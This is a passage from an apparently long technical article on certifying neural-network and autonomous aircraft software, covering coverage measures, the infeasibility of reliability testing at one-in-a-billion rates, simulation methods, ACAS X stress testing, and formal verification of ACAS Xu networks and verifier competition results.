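Finer coverage measures can expose more faults, but not all of them. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen that researchers have proposed since 2017. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and requires a test in every section. With ten sections per neuron, ten tests at 5,250 feet, 5,750 feet and so on up to 9,750 feet would satisfy this measure and still miss the fault. A thousand sections would expose the fault, but the tester would have to know that so many were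 needed.

Requiring tests to cover every possible combination of neurons on and off would also work here, because only four combinations can occur and two of them lie inside the faulty band. But a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these could never occur, but even a tiny fraction of the total would be too many to test.

Some proposed measures also lack properties that engineers take for granted. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that coverage under a leading criterion from 2023 can fall when a test is added and can change with the order of the tests. Engineers could hardly use such a score to decide when they have tested enough.

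The three-neuron network is contrived and its weights are unusually large, but the underlying concern is real. The task force warns that a slightly different situation could produce a drastically different control action, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that learned models can be sensitive to small variations in their inputs.

### A frozen network is not random

A frozen model always produces the same output for the same input, although many people describe learned systems as random. The function f above, for example, returns 1 at 5,010 feet every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes this repeatability and that a trained network lacks it, but the second claim is wrong for a frozen model.

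Training involves chance, since it commonly starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, but chance normally plays no part after training ends. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, define a static model as one whose parameters and architecture stay the same after training and in service. The AIAA task force likewise expects the final design of a neural network controller to be deterministic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of learned systems "neither random nor unpredictable". There are three exceptions, which manufacturers can avoid by design: an adaptive model may give a different output for the same input over time, some programs draw random numbers on purpose, and some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result.

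The link between the requirement and the trained behaviour is statistical. Training reduces the average error over the examples but does not guarantee the right answer for any particular input. Engineers then report the result as a percentage, such as 99.8% correct, which makes the component look like a part that fails at random twice in a thousand uses.

The comparison is misleading because a frozen model's failures fill regions of its input space. In the altitude example, 0.2% is the correct failure rate if every altitude is equally likely, but no aircraft spends equal time at every altitude. An aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute crosses the faulty band in 1.2 seconds, while one told to hold 5,000 feet may drift ten feet high and stay in the band for much of the flight.

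The multiplication that worked for two independent altitude sources fails here too. Suppose the aircraft acts on the correction only after three wrong outputs in a row. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of three together would be

0.002 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 8 × 10⁻⁹.

At a steady 5,010 feet, the chance of failure is 1. A failure rate per flight hour therefore means little without a description of where the aircraft flies, and even then it doesn't show at which altitudes the component fails. The task force concludes that likelihood may be a poor measure of risk for autonomous systems. It suggests that engineers probably need a substitute, but that there may not be a general one.

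Ordinary software is deterministic too, but someone wrote down its boundaries. A tester of the capture rule knows to test around 200 feet because that number is in the requirement and in the code, but no requirement for the pitch correction mentions 5,010 feet. For ordinary software, engineers also rely on traceability and coverage in place of a failure rate, and a network weakens both forms of evidence.

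Engineers also treat errors in handwritten rules and machine-learned models differently. If a handwritten rule gives a wrong answer, it has a bug, which engineers fix. The G-34/WG-114 presentation says a deployed model is also software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". But it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. On that basis, a model can meet its requirement and still give wrong answers under some conditions. Engineers then need to know what those conditions are and whether the rest of the aircraft can cope when it encounters them.

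### What the replies repair

Aircraft software has always stored some behaviour as data, for example in lookup tables, and one could argue that weights are only more of the same. DO-178C classes files of such data as parameter data items and requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks.

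Size is only part of the reason. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but the meaning of one weight in a network depends on all the others. Suppose engineers stored the pitch correction as a table with one entry for every ten feet of altitude. The faulty entry would be a single 1 in a column of zeros, and correcting it would affect only altitudes close to 5,010 feet. In the network, no single number is visibly wrong. Reducing the third neuron's weight from 1,000 to 999 would change the output at every altitude above 5,020 feet, by about half a unit at 10,000 feet.

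The reply succeeds for very small networks. The graph of f is straight between its bends, so its values at five altitudes (sea level, 5,000, 5,010, 5,020 and 10,000 feet) determine it everywhere. An engineer who checked those five would find the fault and could be certain there was no other. Behaviour that comes from data is therefore acceptable in principle, provided someone can check all of it.

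Another reply is to stop asking for traceability into the weights. Agogino and colleagues instead place requirements and evidence on the component as a whole, on the trained model and on the data. For the pitch correction, a component requirement might be that the output stays within 0.1 of zero from sea level to 10,000 feet, and a data requirement might be that the examples include every altitude band. Engineers can then trace a system requirement to the component, and from there to its data and tests. This restores much of the traceability record and gives the tester a criterion for passing. But at least some requirements must be independent of the data. If the data set were the requirement, nobody could show that it was wrong, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

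Under this approach, coverage measures how thoroughly the tests cover the permitted inputs rather than the code. In the example, tests every ten feet would find the fault, but tests every hundred feet would miss it. With five inputs instead of one, the finer spacing would require about 10¹⁵ tests, which would take roughly 320,000 years at a hundred tests a second. Input coverage is a useful substitute for structural coverage, but it protects less well against unintended behaviour because a fault can lie between the test points.

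Requirements are easier to write for some tasks than for others. Collins Aerospace trained a compact network to suggest cruise altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Where such an algorithm exists, engineers can use it to calculate the right answer for any input. It is much harder to write a requirement for a camera system that must recognise a runway.

For the least critical software, the existing rules suffice. Dmitriev and colleagues propose training the network as part of system development, then giving the finished model to the software engineers as their low-level requirements. They conclude that a frozen network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D. The standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at that level, so developers don't have to provide the evidence that is still missing.

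*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the level C objectives for a network that reads airport signs. It reports that the traceability problem makes it practically infeasible to identify requirements that arise from the network's design, and that no relevant measure exists for how well tests cover the low-level requirements. It excludes structural coverage from its scope because the available measures would not be representative.

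Both replies concern learned components, so neither helps with the requirements that an autonomous aircraft lacks. A network that suggests cruise altitudes to a pilot has a clear task and a person to reject bad suggestions, although nobody can trace its weights to requirements. If an aircraft instead used handwritten rules to choose its own emergency landing site, its manufacturer could trace every line of code to a requirement, achieve full MC/DC and pass every test, but the aircraft could still meet an emergency that no requirement covers.

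## How much testing would show that an autonomous aircraft is safe?

If engineers cannot write complete requirements, or trace a network's behaviour to them, they could instead try to measure how often the aircraft fails by flying it. This doesn't require understanding the software, but it takes far more flying than anyone can do.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an aircraft fails catastrophically at an average rate of p per flight hour, and every hour carries the same risk whatever happened before. The chance of surviving one hour is 1 − p, so the chance of n hours without a failure is

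(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

The tester wants to fly so many hours that an aircraft as bad as p would almost certainly have failed by then. For 95% confidence, such an aircraft must have only a 5% chance of getting through:

exp(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

If p is one in a billion, the civil ceiling, then n is 3 billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop, or 342 years for a thousand. The world's jet transports together fly a little over 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025), so the whole fleet would need about 40 years.

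A pass at 95% confidence means that an aircraft failing at rate p or worse would have failed the test at least 19 times in 20, not that the aircraft has a 95% chance of being safe. Even a good aircraft can fail the test. One that averages exactly one failure per billion hours has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure during testing raises the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion, provided that the engineers change nothing in response, because fixing the fault would make it a different aircraft.

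### Why nobody tests conventional software this way

Two papers from 1993 drew this conclusion for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that, at that rate, one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing a single system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They added that test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

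They then examined shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. Testing cannot easily rule out such joint failures in very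 reliable software. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an assessor with no useful prior belief, they found that the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

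t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance that the next thousand will also be failure-free. To have an even chance of a billion more, the assessor must already have seen a billion failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini were also unhappy with the process evidence that aviation authorities accept instead, since good practice does not establish the number either.

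### What autonomy adds

The arithmetic is the same for an autonomous aircraft, but there is less evidence from sources other than testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in a system, which makes operating experience more important. They wrote about self-driving cars, but learned components have the same effect in aircraft because they weaken traceability and coverage.

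Autonomy also makes each hour of experience harder to reuse. The bound assumes that the risk per hour is constant, but a frozen model's failures are concentrated in particular conditions. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might fail once in every 100,000 hours of icing and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour if it spends 1% of its flying time in icing. If the operator moves it to a region where that share is 20%, the rate rises twentyfold to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, although nothing on the aircraft has changed. There is also no pilot aboard to notice the danger and turn back.

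Software updates cause a similar problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Suppose a thousand aircraft fly continuously and receive one update a year. Each version then accumulates 8.8 million flight hours, which can support a claimed failure rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at best, some 340 times the civil ceiling. An adaptive model, which keeps learning in service, may be a different version on every flight.

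Discarding all earlier experience after a small change would be wasteful, but it is hard to say how much of it still counts.

### Starting with a belief

A Bayesian analysis can reduce the test hours needed by taking into account what engineers already know from design reviews, proofs and simulation. But an assessor must normally specify a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, and can make it too optimistic without noticing. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

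When a test has produced no failures, this worst case is simple. Either the aircraft only just meets the goal ε, or its failure rate is barely above the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. The odds in favour of the good case begin at θ/(1 − θ), and n failure-free hours change them to

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n).

Confidence of 95% requires odds of at least 19 to 1. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set p at the death rate of human drivers, 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, and the goal, ε, at a hundredth of that. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

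The same formula gives the following hours for an aircraft with p = 10⁻⁹ and an equally ambitious goal of 10⁻¹¹:

| Initial confidence that the aircraft meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a thousand aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 590 years |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 340 years |
| 90% | 750 million | 86 years |
| 95% | None | None |

At the civil ceiling, almost all the final confidence has to come from the initial belief. An assessor who starts out 90% sure would still need an impossible amount of testing, while one who starts out 95% sure would need none. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same pattern at a lower level of reliability, where an assessor could conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system had an even chance of lasting a million only by already believing something very close to that.

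Such a belief needs its own evidence, and the track record of a development method supplies little. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its product met its ultra-high target, which takes a very large amount of service to establish. The ninth product must also resemble the other eight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better source of evidence is a simple safety channel without machine learning, which backs up the complex system and which engineers can verify by conventional means.

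Their method can also apply experience from one version or place to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required from scratch. This is because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal was for the first city, and it applies to the second only to the extent that the assessor believes the second is no more dangerous. The same figures apply to a new software version instead of a second city.

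*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a milder change, in which a vehicle that has driven in winter will now drive in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without failure were worth about 120 summer ones. The target was a failure rate below one in a thousand, which is a million times less strict than the aircraft figure if one scenario is roughly equated with one flight hour. The paper keeps the vehicle the same and leaves software updates to future work.

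### Making rare failures common in simulation

A computer can simulate flights faster than real time and run many at once, and a simulated crash hurts nobody. But with plain random simulation, known as the Monte Carlo method, most runs are wasted on uneventful flights. Estimating a probability P to within about 10% of its true value takes roughly 100/P runs.

Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in real operation and q(x) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose a violent gust affects one landing in 10,000, and the autopilot mishandles one such gust in a hundred. The true failure probability is one in a million, and plain simulation would need about 100 million landings to estimate it. If engineers put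 a gust in every simulated landing, 10,000 landings produce about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is

100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

This method reduces the testing needed, but its estimate depends on how often gusts occur and which conditions cause failures, and the simulation cannot establish either. If gusts affect one landing in a thousand rather than the assumed one in ten thousand, the true probability of failure is ten times the estimate. If the autopilot also fails in some calm condition that the engineers never sampled, the estimate omits those failures.

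The main difficulty is therefore choosing where to sample. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) let an algorithm choose. It fits a statistical model that takes little compute to the results so far, then picks new tests where that model is most uncertain, along the predicted edge of a failure region, and inside the region. They tried it on a neural network that detects runways, varying the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and reported better estimates from orders of magnitude fewer runs. At the time, the method was being used to supplement the FAA certification process for the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Two inputs are few enough to explore thoroughly, but a real approach also varies in light, weather, runway markings and much else.

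Many failures build up over time instead of following from one bad condition, so engineers can break the accident into stages. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, by Romani de Oliveira and Musiak of Boeing (2018), builds on a technique that does this. The technique runs many simulations in parallel, copies the ones that reach an intermediate stage, such as two aircraft coming too close, and drops the rest. Multiplying the chances of passing from each stage to the next gives the probability of the accident. If there are six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, the probability is one in a million, but each stage is easy to observe.

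### Searching for a collision: the ACAS X study

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail, but doesn't estimate how often it will fail. The best-documented aviation example concerns ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its predecessor, TCAS, relies on handwritten rules. The designers of ACAS X instead had a computer work out which advice best balances safety with avoiding unnecessary alerts, using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

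Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes that they obtained from the FAA. They ran the actual ACAS X software inside a simulated encounter. The starting positions of two aircraft came from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. The search algorithm then controlled the random choices behind each pilot's manoeuvres, second by second, and received a score at the end of each run:

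- a bonus if the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed;
- in either case, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the manoeuvres, which is higher for more ordinary flying.

The last item gives a higher score to collisions reached through plausible manoeuvres, which stops the algorithm from simply making one pilot dive at the other. After each run, the algorithm focused more on the choices that had scored well.

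The search found 18 near-collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, found none. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in one of the three-aircraft cases the search found, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, so all three followed the same vertical instruction and closed in on one another. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

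The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a collision and used an algorithm to search for one, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters don't demonstrate safety either, because the search may have missed possible collisions. Lee and colleagues accept both limits, and they judged most of the two-aircraft cases very rare in actual operations.

They also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only one system failed. ACAS X had 28 near-collisions that TCAS avoided, from 10 starting positions, and TCAS had 39 that ACAS X avoided, from 22. So ACAS X, the safer system, had weaknesses that TCAS lacked. It tends to alert later, which reduces nuisance warnings but occasionally leaves too little time when aircraft climb or descend fast.

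The evidence on overall safety came from large numbers of ordinary simulations. In one set of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS, a reduction of 17%. Other sets showed reductions of up to 54%. These probabilities are measurable because each simulation starts with an encounter that is already dangerous. Engineers can estimate how often such encounters occur separately, from radar data. Flight testing alone would have taken too long. Katz and colleagues put the present rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system was no worse would take about 2 billion collision-free hours, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

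### How well must the simulator match flight?

All these results come from simulators, which simplify real flight. The simulator used in the stress tests had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds. Real pilots' responses vary, and some do the opposite of what they are told. Simplifications can also overstate the risk. The simulated pilots received no early traffic alerts, which in reality would make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft rarer.

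The direct way to check a simulator is to fly some of the simulated conditions and compare the results. The zero-failure bound limits this check too:

chance of failure in flight ≤ chance of failure in the simulator + chance that the simulator wrongly shows a safe flight.

Suppose engineers fly 300 conditions, chosen at random from those expected in service, and the simulator is right about all of them. They can then be 95% confident that it is wrong in no more than 1% of conditions. Even if the simulator predicts only one failure in a billion flights, the evidence still supports a failure probability of only about 1% or less, because the aircraft might fail wherever the simulator is wrong. To reduce that 1% to one in a billion by comparison alone, engineers would need 3 billion comparison flights with no mismatches. Littlewood and Strigini recommend being at least this cautious about any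 modelling assumption, by assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

Simulation is still worth using, because engineers can rely on physics as well as counting to decide whether to trust it. The forces on a wing usually change smoothly with speed and angle, so if the simulator matches measurements at a few well-chosen points, engineers can infer how well it works between them. Software doesn't behave this smoothly, but engineers don't have to model it because they can run the real program in the simulator, as Lee and colleagues did. The hard things to model are neither smooth nor available as code, such as the behaviour of other pilots or the appearance of a wet runway at dusk. An autonomous aircraft depends on these more than an ordinary autopilot does.

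Records from real operation can also require simulation. If a safety monitor overrides the main system, nobody sees what would have happened without the override. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts must reconstruct the missing outcome, and that the result depends on the model they use. They also show that a failure log that doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

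Authorities give credit for simulation when they can check it against flight tests. American and European rules for automatic landing in poor visibility limit the chance of touching down outside a set part of the runway to about one in a million. Demonstrating that in the air would take 3 million landings, so manufacturers simulate large numbers of landings with varying winds and weights, and fly far fewer to validate the simulator. For ACAS X, the large encounter studies went to RTCA, the American body that also publishes DO-178C. RTCA accepted the system in 2018 as the successor to TCAS, partly because of a comparison that would not be available for a wholly new kind of aircraft. TCAS had been in service for decades, and a simulator error that affects both systems equally does little harm to a comparison between them.

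### Asking less of the tests

The remaining option is to design the aircraft so that its safety does not depend on a failure probability nobody can measure. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, which never allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection.

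*Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) proposes using mathematical proof in place of the measurements that require the most testing. Its example is a flight computer with five processors that vote, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. To reach a failure probability of one in a billion, the chance that a single fault defeats the voting must be below about two in a million. Measuring that would require deliberately injecting over a million faults, which would take 1.9 years of nonstop testing at one a minute. The paper instead proposes designing the voting so that no single fault can defeat it, and proving this. Engineers would still have to measure how often processors break, which is feasible.

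## Can mathematical proof replace testing for a neural network?

Each test checks one input, so testing can miss faults at the inputs in between. A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody would have thought to test. If a network is small and its requirement is precise, software can often find such a proof in seconds, and the proof is better evidence than any number of tests. But it shows only that the network's output meets the written requirement, not that the aircraft will behave as it should.

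### What the software has to show

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, define the problem for a network f. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For the three-neuron pitch correction described earlier, X might be every altitude from sea level to 10,000 feet, and Y every output within 0.1 of zero. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or run out of time.

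Exact answers are possible because a neuron of the form max(0, z) has only two modes. It is off when it outputs zero and on when it outputs z. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find its largest and smallest outputs exactly. Repeating this for every combination of modes gives the exact range for the full network, but the number of combinations can double with each added neuron.

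*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. One reason is that a network can encode a logical formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that can produce a certain output only if such a formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known program can do. The worst case need not be typical, though. Four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's formulas, which had up to 100 variables each.

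### Bounding and branching

Verifiers save time by ruling out many combinations at once. A tiny network shows how. It has one input, x, and two identical neurons:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x), y = a − b.

Because a and b are always equal, y is always 0. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but much too wide, because the calculation does not use the fact that a and b are equal.

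Splitting the range at x = 0 gives the exact answer for negative x, where both neurons are off and y is 0. For positive x, interval arithmetic still gives a range of −1 to 1 for y. To get the exact answer there, the verifier must also keep track of a and b as expressions in x. Both equal x, so y = x − x = 0.

Splitting on every neuron would bring back the exponential cost, so verifiers first see how far they can get without it. They enclose each undecided neuron between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below sx, where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for a and the lower line for b gives

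y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − sx.

With s = ½, the right-hand side is ½ for every x, and the same argument in reverse gives y ≥ −½. This halves the width of the range without any splitting. A slope of 0 or 1 would not have narrowed it, so good verifiers search for the best slopes. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through the network layer by layer. The "linear" in its name refers to the straight lines and is unrelated to linear verification.

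Most leading verifiers combine these steps in a method called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for all of X, and if they lie inside Y, the proof is finished. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing an input range or by treating one neuron's on and off modes separately, and starts again on each part. A neuron that stays in one mode throughout a part needs no further splitting.

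For the pitch correction, interval arithmetic gives a useless range of −998 to 998. Splitting on the three neurons leaves four parts:

| Altitude (feet) | f(x) | Within 0.1 of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | 0 | Proved |
| 5,000 to 5,010 | 1000x − 500 | No: reaches 1 at 5,010 feet |
| 5,010 to 5,020 | 502 − 1000x | No: starts at 1 |
| 5,020 to 10,000 | 0 | Proved |

A hundred random tests would probably have missed this fault. The verifier finds it and proves that there is no other fault between sea level and 10,000 feet.

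### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known application of these methods to aviation is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. It gives remote pilots instructions to turn rather than climb or descend. According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), NASA's Ikhana aircraft has flown demonstrations of the system.

As in the rest of ACAS X, a computer worked out the advice in advance. The advice filled a very large table, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar constants). At four bytes per parameter, all 45 would fit in about 2.3 megabytes, which suggests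 that the table took up over two gigabytes.

A network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the option with the lowest score.

In 2017, a verifier called Reluplex attempted to prove ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network must instruct a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex adapted the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programming. It treated the input and output of each neuron as separate variables and repeatedly repaired pairs that broke the max(0, z) rule. Later work checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. These checks originally took from seconds to days, and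 some never finished.

At the 2026 competition, three verifiers completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Of the statements checked, 139 were true and 47 were false.

Neither the 139 proofs nor the 47 counterexamples show whether the aircraft will avoid collisions, because each covers the network's output at a single moment. A network that always instructs a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead may reverse the turn a second later, and one that fails to instruct a turn at one moment may do so at the next, early enough to avoid a collision. To find out whether aircraft collide, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each instruction moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next input.

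### Collisions in the closed loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop was safe. They assumed easy conditions in which the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft followed every instruction exactly and immediately. A real system would have to cope with much worse, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

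They worked backwards from the collision. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and had lost vertical separation. They divided all such states into 1,267,200 small cells, according to position, speed, heading, previous instruction and whether the aircraft were approaching each other vertically. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the instruction that led to the cell. They repeated this second by second. If any path reached back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where every encounter begins, a collision was possible; otherwise, the system was safe.

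The researchers rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before giving it to the network, to keep the number of cases finite. They therefore had to replay any collision on the original networks, without rounding, to check that it was real.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the instruction changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

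Random simulation would have struggled to find some of these encounters. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million simulations in which the aircraft approached each other vertically, and only about seven ended in a collision. In those collisions, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

They obtained one proof of safety, for a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises). The proof took 32 minutes and covered only the version with rounded inputs. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, even that version was unsafe.

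These results concern networks trained on an early prototype, and do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. Compression may not have caused every collision. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the other came within range but still could not avoid a collision, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. But the study does show that five years of proofs about the individual networks had not established whether the aircraft would collide.

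Proofs about a component can still contribute to a proof about the system if engineers choose the right properties. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes earlier work that started from the aircraft's motion and derived what the network must output in each situation to keep the closed loop safe. A verifier can then check that the network produces those outputs. The original ten properties were not derived this way. They described sensible advice, but nobody had shown that following it would prevent a collision.

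### What verifiers can prove now

Thirteen verifiers took part in the main track of the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
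|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

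The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with fewer than 80,000. The range of inputs matters more. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers also contain several kinds of curved function, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than max(0, z).

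The solve rates also depend on which problems researchers submit. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the vision transformer problems, left out those that a simple method could prove. For another set, researchers deliberately included many hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60. It had solved 95% of the 60,000 problems from which they drew that set, in up to 1,000 seconds each.

The same verifier also won the previous year's competition, solving 2,575 problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problems changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a clearer sign of change. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner,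 and gave no incorrect answers.

The properties vary as much as the networks. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, along with three kinds of requirement:

- Robustness: a small change in the readings must not change the estimate much.
- Monotonicity: if the readings shift in a given direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
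- If-then: readings within stated ranges must give an estimate within a stated range.

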